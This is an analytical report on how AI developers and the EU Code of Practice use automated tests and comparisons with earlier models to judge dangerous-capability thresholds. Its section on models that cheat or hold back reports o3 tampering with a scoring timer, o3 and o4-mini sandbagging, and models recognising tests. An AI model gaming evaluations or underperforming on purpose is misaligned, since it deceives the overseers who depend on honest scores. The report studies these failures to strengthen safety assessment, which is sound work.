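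OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering more evidence and running further evaluations. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks, without a human directing it at every stage. The early scores had pointed in the right direction, but OpenAI needed the additional work to establish that. During that work, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

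### Early-warning evaluations and alert thresholds

Google sets its cut-offs to leave time before a model reaches a capability threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its "early warning evaluations" in May of that year, it said it would run them often enough to get this notice. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in force since April, pairs the capability thresholds with "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company that a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. An alert threshold can draw on expert judgement and other information as well as test scores.

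An alert has to be far enough below the danger point to allow for progress before the next full assessment. Suppose a model at the capability threshold would score 70% on a test, scores are rising by 5 percentage points a month, and the next full assessment is four months away. The alert has to be at 50% or lower, before any allowance for sampling error. If the rate of progress doubles, an alert at 50% gives only two months' notice, so the company has to lower it to 30% or test every two months. Google's framework provides for more frequent tests and adjusted alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate.

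The weak point of an alert based on automated tests is the forecast of how fast capabilities will grow. METR found that o3's ability to work on its own exceeded what METR had projected from earlier trends. A company that had set its alert using those trends would have had less warning than it planned for.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response, which will usually include stronger safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold, it may respond by updating the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the assessment shows that the alert threshold was too cautious. But it also means that reaching an alert threshold commits Google only to an investigation, and outsiders would need to see that investigation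 to judge whether Google had good reason to change the threshold or did so for convenience.

Google also uses light versions of these tests to decide whether it can skip a full assessment. It fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except in some low-risk cases, such as a release to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it checks general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin to see whether the model has materially improved. It may then run automated early-warning tests to confirm that the new version is still below the capability threshold. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has materially improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

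### Saturated tests

A rule-out test stops working when models get good at it. If a new model scores 95%, the developer learns only that it has one of the abilities an attack requires. Anthropic's quick biology tests had stopped working in this way by February 2026.

Once a developer's models can pass an easy test, it needs a harder one, which reduces the safety margin. A model that fails an easy test is well below the threshold. A harder test measures something closer to the dangerous ability itself, so a model that narrowly fails it may be only one release away from the threshold. Eventually, models fail only tests that are about as difficult as the threat, and these are usually too slow and expensive to automate.

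When a model saturates a test, its high score gives the developer no grounds for concluding that the model is below the risk threshold. The developer then has to gather better evidence or apply the stricter safeguards, so saturation does not by itself leave a dangerous model under weak safeguards. That can happen if the developer avoids the choice, for example by raising the cut-off after seeing the score or declaring that the old test was never relevant.

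### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation is more dangerous because it produces low scores, which look like evidence that the model is below the threshold. Allowing more attempts can raise a score substantially. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving each task in a test, it will score about 10% with a single attempt per task. With ten independent attempts, and credit for any success, it will score about 65%. The same model would therefore fall below a 50% cut-off with one attempt per task and above it with ten.

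How much repeated attempts help depends on the pattern of failures. They do not help a model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others. An attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked. This is easy when breaking into a computer system, but much harder for a beginner choosing among ten laboratory protocols.

Some of Anthropic's early tests left out techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. When the company admitted this in October 2024, it said there was a low risk that the tests had substantially underestimated the models' capabilities. But an employee who had worked on the policy wrote in an online discussion soon afterwards that there had been significant under-elicitation. The employee added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed them over.

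The employee's defence is the more plausible of the two. A wide safety margin is meant to allow for such mistakes, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. But the argument is partly circular, because the tests Anthropic used to measure the margin included the weak tests. If a test understates a model's ability, it also overstates the margin. To rely on the margin, the company needed an independent reason to think the missing techniques could not close it. It also cannot reuse the argument indefinitely, because the margin shrinks with every stronger model.

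When a model is near a risk threshold, developers can test the version that could plausibly score highest. In 2025, OpenAI considered GPT-5's main reasoning model close to the High threshold in biology, so it also tested the "pro" version, which does more computing in parallel and could therefore score higher on some tests.

Google thinks under-elicitation is less of a concern for AI research than for weapons. Outsiders may try much harder than Google does to get weapons help from its models, so its weapons tests have to be conservative. But Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort than it does into using the models for AI research. It may therefore judge the AI research threshold partly by how much its models speed up its own work. This is a sensible way to avoid artificial tests, but it reveals an ability only after staff have begun to use it.

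### Models that cheat or hold back

The methods discussed so far assume that a model tries to do the task. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results, can also teach it to get the reward without doing the task. METR tested o3 over 15 days and found that it tried to do this in about 1% of all task attempts. The rate was much higher in some tasks. In one, the model had to make software run faster, and in 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring function, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time.

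METR counted these runs as failures. That is the natural choice for measuring how much honest work a model can do, but it is not the cautious choice in a rule-out test, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. A developer can check how much this matters by calculating the score twice, once with the cheating runs as failures and once with them as passes. If both scores are far enough below the cut-off, the conclusion does not depend on the choice.

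A model can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes sandbagged when it helped them towards a goal that Apollo had given them and strongly pushed them to pursue. This shows that the models were capable of sandbagging, but not that they did it in ordinary capability tests. METR saw nothing in o3's outputs to suggest sandbagging, but noted that it would not necessarily be visible there. Detecting it reliably would probably require analysing a model's internal reasoning.

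Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this problem worse. It doesn't distort a capability score if the model tries its best anyway. But a model that can tell tests from real use can hold back only in the tests, and its low scores are then weak evidence of what it would do for a user. More realistic tasks make tests harder to recognize, but they take longer to build and grade.

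Even a small amount of sandbagging can invalidate a rule-out. Suppose a model passes 40% of the tasks and fails 60%, and one in six of the failures is deliberate. Its true ability is then 50%, the cut-off in the earlier example. More tasks would not help, because the model would hold back on a share of those too. The two responses in OpenAI's framework are to find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it. OpenAI can only make that estimate if it knows roughly how often the model holds back, which is hard to detect.

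METR concluded from its work on o3 that evaluators who see a model only after training can give only limited assurance that it is safe. Tests during development could strengthen that assurance, because an unexplained drop in a score from one checkpoint to the next would be a warning sign.

### Short tests and physical work

Tests that a program can grade are mostly short computer tasks, but many of the threats involve weeks of physical work by people. Failure on a short task is still informative if the longer job includes that task. For example, a model that cannot find one flaw in a program is unlikely to carry out a month-long cyberattack alone. But several thresholds concern how much a model helps a person, and that person may do the parts the model cannot.

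An AI model's score when tested alone may overstate what a novice can achieve with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Where this happens, a rule-out test based on the model's score alone errs on the side of caution for novices. An expert who can spot and correct the model's mistakes might well do better than either the model alone or a novice using it.

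The study also shows large benefits on computer-based tasks but leaves open whether they carry over to a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of that question so far. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet only (76 people). Everyone worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour course on using AI.

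The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in research. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Participants in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

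Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial did not show that AI helped people finish the core tasks, but it did not rule out a large benefit.

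The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six fewer days. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. Combining the data from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Even taken at face value, it does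 not rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

The trial is good evidence that a high test score does not prove a model is above a threshold. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, including a test of practical virology. In the laboratory, they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that beginners would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some of the gap may come from how people used the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But participants who used AI more did not succeed more often at cell culture.

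It also shows that experts can easily pick the wrong ability for a rule-out test. The researchers expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it in person from a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it. DNA assembly and virus production were much harder than expected. A developer who assumed that beginners could not learn cell culture on their own, and ruled out a threat because a model could not teach it, would have relied on a step that many attackers could do without AI.

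An attacker could have more time than the trial's participants, who had at most 156 hours, whereas Anthropic's biological threshold allowed for up to a year of work. But the trial gave participants an equipped laboratory and didn't test whether they could obtain materials. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

The models have also changed since the trial, most of which used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had to make decisions about stronger models that no participant had used.

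A trial would have to be much larger to rule out a doubling. If about 6% of people succeed without AI, and AI makes no difference, researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance that the one-sided 95% upper bound on the ratio of success rates falls below two. That is more than five times the size of the largest trial so far, and the result would apply only to the models the participants used.

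## Comparison with an earlier model judged acceptable

Anthropic's exemption for small gains was one use of a more general argument. If an earlier model (the reference model) posed an acceptable risk under certain safeguards, a new model that is no more capable in the ways relevant to that risk should also be acceptable under those safeguards. This argument can save developers a great deal of work, because comparing two models on a dangerous task is usually easier than measuring how dangerous either one is.

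### What the argument assumes

The comparison is only reliable if the developer was right about the reference model. If testers elicited that model's abilities poorly or overlooked a threat, every later assessment that relies on it repeats the mistake, however careful the comparison. The comparison also can't support a firmer conclusion than the original assessment did. If the developer put the reference model under strict safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, a similar model needs the same safeguards, and the comparison gives no reason to think that the similar model is below the threshold.

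The tests must also cover the abilities relevant to the risk, and they must bring out the full abilities of both models. A set of coding and science benchmarks can miss a gain in virology. If testers put more effort into getting the best performance from the reference model, or if the new model performs below its ability more often, the new model will look weaker than it is.

Another assumption is that the safeguards work equally well on both models. Users may find it easier to talk the new model out of its refusals, or the new model may be more likely to take harmful actions on its own. The developer must also offer the two models on similar terms, since new tools or a fine-tuning service can make misuse easier.

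Finally, the risk from the reference model must still be acceptable. Attackers may have found better ways to use the model since its release, or another product may now supply a step that it could not help with. If such changes have made its risk unacceptable, a new model with equal capabilities is unacceptable too.

Developers sometimes make a similar argument about models that other companies have already released. Google considers a model's release more acceptable if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because releasing one more adds little risk. But the overall risk could still be high, and every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others' models. The argument is stronger for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than one anybody can download.

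### The European Union's version

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the most exact version of the comparison. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and this chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. Before placing a model on the EU market, providers that sign it must carry out a full risk assessment, in which they identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process.

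Measure 1.2 also requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. The provider chooses and justifies when to run them, for example on a set date, at a set amount of training compute, or when the model gets wider user access or new tools. These evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standards for a full assessment, which cover scientific rigour, elicitation, staffing and time (at least 20 business days for most evaluations). Poor results can lead the provider to look more closely or to repeat the full process, but lighter-touch evaluations do not replace the full assessment before release.

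The Code also reduces the work in a full assessment by letting a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify for harmful manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

Under Appendix 2.1, a model can be a safe reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter. Alternatively, the provider has completed a full assessment and judged the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
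2. The provider knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models. It also assumes it for other companies' models if the provider has everything it would need to assess them fully, including the weights.
3. The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

Because of the date in the first condition, an older model can be a reference even if nobody has fully assessed it under the Code. The experts who drafted the chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic had assessed o3 and Opus 4 under their own policies, but the Code does not require even that kind of assessment for an older reference model. Without a rule like this, there would have been no reference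 models when the Code began. The rule matters less for the strongest new models, which are more capable than those of 2025. But it has no expiry date, so a provider can still use it for a small new model that is no more capable than a leading model of mid-2025.

Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for the new model:

1. After identifying its risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
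2. Its scores on light benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

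Requiring *all* the scores to be no higher than the reference model's would be very strict without some tolerance. If two equally capable models were tested on ten independent benchmarks, the new one would score no higher on all ten only about once in a thousand comparisons. The Code therefore allows for a negligible error and lets the provider disregard "minor increases" in capability that bring no material increase in risk. But the provider must keep "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement errors and anything it does not know about the reference model.

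The Code gives no figures for "negligible", "minor" or "sufficiently wide". To disregard a minor increase, the provider also has to judge how it affects the risk, a judgement the benchmarks were supposed to make easier.

### What a provider may then skip

A provider whose model qualifies as similarly safe or safer is exempt from several duties:

- Appendix 3.5 no longer requires independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk as part of the full assessment.
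- Measure 3.5 no longer requires the provider to give such evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Measure 7.6 no longer requires an updated report to the AI Office every six months, provided that the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified.
- Measure 10.2 no longer requires the provider to publish a summary of the report. If all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its safety framework either.

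Commitment 7 still requires the provider to produce the report and explain in it how both models meet their conditions. The Code does not exempt the provider from doing its own evaluations, but it allows less scrutiny where the risk is lower and does not require the provider to repeat work that is still valid.

Most of these exemptions let a provider skip independent tests if it decides that its new model is similarly safe, even though those tests might have shown the decision to be wrong. The AI Office can read the provider's justification, but the public may never see it.

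A reference model can lose its status, for instance if a serious incident gives the provider reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it, or to do all the work it had skipped. That is a long time at the current pace of releases. Android Authority counted three releases of Google's Flash models in six weeks in the summer of 2026. The provider may have to act sooner if the incident also undermines the case for a model that relied on the reference. It must then update that model's report within a reasonable time, and may keep offering the model only if its risks are acceptable.

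### Showing that a model is no worse

If a reference model passes 40 of 100 tasks and a new model passes 44 of another 100, a standard statistical test would find no significant difference between them. This does not show that they are equally capable, because the results are also compatible with an increase of more than 15 percentage points in the pass rate.

A small test can miss a real difference. If a new model's true pass rate is 50% and the reference model's is 40%, a test with 50 tasks for each has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the increase. A developer that treated "no significant difference" as proof of safety could therefore make that result more likely by running a smaller test.

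The solution is to make the developer prove that any increase is small. Medical researchers do this when they test whether a new drug is no worse than an existing one. The developer decides in advance on the largest increase it can tolerate, *m*, and accepts the new model only if the upper confidence bound on the difference is below it:

(p₁ − p₀) + z·√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀) < m

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the pass rates of the new model and the reference model, *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of tasks, and *z* is again 1.645. In the example with 100 tasks each, the observed difference is 4 points and the allowance for chance is 11.5, so the upper bound is 15.5 points. The new model would fail the test with any tolerance below 15.5 points.

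A tight tolerance requires many tasks. If both models complete 40% of the tasks and the tolerance is 3 points, the developer needs about 1,440 tasks for each model. Even then, a new model exactly as capable as the earlier one would pass the comparison only about half the time, because it will often score slightly higher by chance. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 3,300 tasks for each model.

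Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks no longer matter. The uncertainty then depends on how often one model passes a task that the other fails. If that happens on 10% of the tasks, split evenly between the two models, about 300 tasks are enough instead of 1,440. The models should also have the same tools and number of attempts.

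The tolerance must be no larger than the gap between the cut-off and the upper bound on the reference model's score. If the cut-off is 50% and the upper bound is 47%, the tolerance can be at most 3 points. A tolerance chosen because it sounds small may be larger than the gap, and a new model could then pass the comparison while scoring above the cut-off. If the reference model only just passed, there is no room for a tolerance, and the developer should test the new model against the cut-off directly.

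The Code requires benchmarks to meet its standards for scientific rigour, though it does not prescribe this calculation. The European Commission lists large enough samples and statistical power (a test's chance of detecting a real difference) among the ways to show this rigour. A provider that reported only "no significant difference" from a few dozen tasks would have a weak case.

### Drift across generations

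A small tolerance can add up over several releases. If a reference model scores 40% and each new model may score 3 points more than the one before it, the next five can score 43%, 46%, 49%, 52% and 55%. Every comparison is within the tolerance, but the total increase is 15 points, and the fourth new model exceeds a cut-off of 50%.

A developer can prevent the drift by comparing every new model with the last fully assessed one, as under Anthropic's fourfold rule. The model at 43% would pass, but the one at 46% would not, and the developer would have to assess it fully before using it as a new reference.

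The Code does not explicitly forbid a chain of comparisons. A model released since the Code came out can be a reference only if it has completed the full process. A model that qualified by comparison may have skipped parts of that process, which suggests that it cannot be a reference. But a provider could reply that the model completed every part the Code required for it. Google's framework is clearer, because Google compares later versions with the last checkpoint that went through its full capability assessment.

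A developer that keeps using an old model as the reference has to keep that model available, run new benchmarks on it and test it with current tools, or the scores will not be comparable. The benchmarks also have to leave room for improvement. If the reference model scored 98% on a test, a much more capable successor could score at most 2 points more, so it would always pass if the tolerance were 3 points.

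### Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic used this kind of comparison when it released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026. Sonnet models are less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models, and Sonnet 5's *System Card* (2026) states that the model "does not advance our capability frontier". For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic therefore ran only automated tests and left out expert red-teaming and human trials. It tested several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score among them on each test.

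For AI research, Anthropic relied on its finding that Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, did not cross the threshold. It had not seen AI double the pace of progress over a sustained period, and Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Sonnet 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on all five tasks that Anthropic reported:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 |
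|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 285× | 372× | 431× |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.80 | 4.78 | 4.51 |
| Speeding up language-model training | 26× | 51× | 70× |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.9 | 24.7 | 29.6 |
| Building a compiler (complex tests passed) | 76.1% | 70.4% | 85.3% |

This is good evidence for the comparison because the gaps are wide and all in the same direction. The tests were no longer much use for ruling out the threshold directly, since recent models had passed the highest mark on all but the compiler task. But four of the five tests have no maximum score, so Anthropic could still use them to rank its models.

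Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Sonnet 5 crossed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. On a test of practical virology, the model scored 0.45, about twice the experts' average of 0.221 but below Opus 4.8 (0.47) and Mythos 5 (0.56). Anthropic therefore gave it the same kind of strong safeguards as earlier models, without claiming that it was below the threshold.

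For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 and repeated its conclusion about that model. It judged that the model would give limited help to people who could not already develop such weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up those who could. The evidence that the models are comparable is weaker here, because Sonnet 5 beat both Opus models under most conditions in a test of predicting which modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. On a strict reading of the EU Code's benchmark condition, Opus 4.8 could not be the reference unless Anthropic showed that the increase was minor. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on this test, so it would have been a safer reference if Anthropic had judged its risk acceptable.

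Test conditions can also distort a comparison. On one long virology task, Sonnet 5 scored 0.79, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and below Opus 4.7's 0.82. But Sonnet 5 had been unable to complete some subtasks because its access to outside databases was limited, and it had lost marks for leaving out small steps. Anthropic rightly did not treat the lower score as evidence of weaker ability.

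Comparing capabilities also did not settle how the model would behave. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 less well aligned than its recent Opus and Mythos models, although Sonnet 5 was less capable. Sonnet 5 also mentioned much more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. This makes low scores harder to trust, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour. The company assessed alignment separately and judged the risk very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

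### Google's Flash models

Google has often relied on a Pro model's results when releasing a Flash model, which is faster and cheaper. In the simplest case, in December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) noted that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the company's Critical Capability Levels. Since Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Pro, Google concluded that Flash was unlikely to reach one either.

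The next Pro model was closer to one of those levels. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), a full assessment in February found the model below the alert thresholds for every risk except cyberattacks, where it had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google therefore no longer had the safety buffer for cyberattacks that its alert thresholds are meant to provide.

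Gemini 3.1 Pro then became the reference for three cheaper models. For the first, in May, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports extra cyber tests, and so does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the card for a July release. The card for the cheapest of the three, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), mentions none. But these models were not simply weaker than their reference:

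| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro (reference) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 54.2% | 58.7% | 54.2% |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 42.6% | 63.9% | 39.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 76.2% | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (knowledge work, rating) | 965 | 1421 | 1140 |

Google acknowledged that the new models excelled at coding and working as agents, but found no material increase in the areas its safety framework covers. That is possible, since a model can improve at office work without getting better at helping make a weapon. But AI research is one of those areas, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 21 points more than its reference on machine-learning engineering. The model card does not give the results of the safety tests behind Google's conclusion. Under the EU Code's conditions, which also cover general capabilities,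 Gemini 3.1 Pro would be a poor reference for this model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the Flash model Google fully assessed in August reached the alert thresholds for both cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some experts got accurate and usable information from it at every stage of two weapons scenarios. Google still judged the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it to get some of the details.

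Gemini 3.7 Flash is a newer model, so this does not prove that the earlier comparisons were wrong. For AI research, it supports Google's earlier judgement, because even the newer model stayed below the alert threshold. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had been below the alert threshold for weapons, so a cheaper model had now shown more capability in a dangerous area than the older Pro model. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model is less dangerous because it belongs to a cheaper line.

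The next comparison, in September, is the hardest to accept without more evidence. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) uses Gemini 3.7 Flash as the reference and again reports no material increase in the relevant areas. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been fully assessed, rather than cleared by a comparison with an earlier model. But it had already reached alert thresholds for two risks, so Google could not rely on its usual buffer for either. The card gives no details of extra tests for those risks. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* also promised customers "substantial gains from 3.7 Flash", including in reasoning about specialised subjects. Both claims may be true, but readers need to see the scores because the reference was so close to the critical levels.

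### When a smaller model is more dangerous

A lower price can make up for lower ability if an attacker can try many times and tell which attempt worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $12 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $2.50. Suppose each attempt at an attack takes a million output tokens and succeeds 10% of the time with Pro and 4% with Flash-Lite, and that attempts are independent. For $60, the attacker can make five attempts with Pro, with a 41% chance of at least one success, or 24 attempts with Flash-Lite, with a 62% chance. A comparison based on one attempt per task would rank Pro as more dangerous, even though Flash-Lite gives this attacker a better chance of success.

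When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber abilities and accounted for the cost of running the model, a mode that spends more computation on reasoning did considerably worse than the ordinary version. A developer could likewise compare two models by giving each the same budget instead of the same number of attempts.

Speed has a similar effect when attackers are racing to use a software flaw before its owner fixes it. A model that can search databases, run code or operate a computer may also complete tasks that a more capable model without those tools cannot. Developers will miss this difference if they test both models without tools. The EU Code lists access to tools and the ability to run a model at scale as sources of risk, but it leaves both out of its list of differences to check between a new model and its reference. A provider therefore has to consider them under the broader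 condition that it has no other reasonable grounds to expect more risk.

A small model can also overtake larger ones in a single skill that its developer trains it for. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* describes a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash specialised in security. Google's Chrome team found that it produced 2.6 times as many correct fixes for flaws in the browser as the best commercial models, which are much larger. The security company Wiz reported that it did better than other leading models on a test of breaking into systems, at between a half and a fifth of the cost. These are Google's own claims about a product it is promoting. Fixing flaws is defensive work, but finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it, and Google has restricted the model to members of a special access programme, according to Android Authority.

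## A worked case: Claude Haiku 4.5

In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, its baseline safeguards, although its previous two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were under ASL-3. The decision combined a rule-out with a comparison and relied entirely on automated tests. Anthropic published most of the scores, so outsiders can check how well they support the conclusion.

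Haiku models are small and fast. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, Anthropic said the model offered coding performance similar to Claude Sonnet 4's at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 five months earlier and also used it as the reference model for safety.

### What Anthropic tested and what it left out

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* had invoked the exemption for small gains and described the tests of Opus 4.1 as voluntary. Anthropic treated the tests of Haiku 4.5 as required by its policy and ran them to confirm that the model did not need ASL-3.

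Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model (versions saved at different stages of training), including several helpful-only ones. It reported the results of the snapshot that scored highest on most tests, and found no statistically significant difference between those results and the released version's. This approach is cautious, but slightly less so than reporting the best score on each test, because another snapshot may have scored higher on some tests. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic had included every snapshot's scores in its internal capability report.

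Anthropic did not run expert red-teaming or human uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. It also gave low priority to saturated tests. Government partners had tested some earlier models before release, but Anthropic did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model, so it did not ask them to test it.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had skipped uplift trials and outside red-teaming for Sonnet 4.5 as well. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's automated scores resembled those of Opus 4, which was under ASL-3, so Anthropic applied ASL-3 to it too. But for Haiku 4.5, the company used light testing to justify the weaker safeguards, which don't include the filters that ASL-3 requires. In tests of Opus 4, those filters had blocked every harmful answer about biology that the model would otherwise have given. Haiku 4.5 occasionally answered harmful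 questions about biological and radiological weapons with general information, though Anthropic judged the answers far too vague to help an attacker.

### The scores

The table compares the two models' scores, as Anthropic reported them when it released Haiku 4.5. The last column gives the level at which each test stops being evidence that a model is below the threshold.

| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cut-off |
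|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench: laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 | Human level on all four LAB-Bench sets |
| LAB-Bench: DNA sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 | As above |
| LAB-Bench: cloning | 0.45 | 0.49 | As above |
| LAB-Bench: scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 | As above |
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.221 |
| Long-Form Virology Task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Long-Form Virology Task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
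| Synthesis screening, criterion 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 | A complete design that evades screening |
| Synthesis screening, criterion 4 | 0.50 | Not given | As above |
| Hard SWE-bench tasks | 16.45/45 (36.6%) | 15.4/42 (36.7%) | 50% |
| Cybench | 15/32 | 22/32 | None |

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. The virology questions combine text with images, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct answers and no wrong ones. In the two long-form tasks, the model uses software tools to work through the stages of obtaining a dangerous virus. The synthesis screening test measures whether a model could get dangerous DNA past the checks that manufacturers run on orders. It has five criteria, and both models got the maximum score on the three the table leaves out.

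The SWE-bench tasks are real bug reports from software projects, and each bug would take an engineer more than an hour to fix. Cybench consists of hacking challenges, and a model passes a challenge if it succeeds at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so the Cybench result could not decide the safety level.

Anthropic reported in May that Sonnet 4 solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges, but in October it gave the figure as 22 of 32. Both figures can be right if Sonnet 4 failed all seven challenges that Anthropic later dropped, or if Anthropic ran the test again. Haiku 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 4 by either figure.

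### How Anthropic explained the higher scores

Anthropic wrote that Haiku 4.5 scored "clearly below" Sonnet 4 on three of the five biology tests. That description fits the second virology task, where the gap was 41 points, but it overstates the difference on LAB-Bench. Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse on three of the four LAB-Bench sets and 9 points better on the fourth, so the two models' simple averages were almost identical, at 0.573 and 0.578. The gap on the virology questions was 4 points, and both models scored well above the experts' average of 22.1%. Anthropic had already stopped treating that test as a valid rule-out and kept it mainly for comparing models.

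The most worrying result came from the first long-form virology task. Under Anthropic's published rule, a score below 50% on these tasks helps rule out the need for ASL-3, a score above 80% points towards it, and anything in between requires more evaluation. Haiku 4.5 scored 76%, near the top of the middle range. Its score was also closer to the 85% of Opus 4.1, an ASL-3 model, than to Sonnet 4's 60%.

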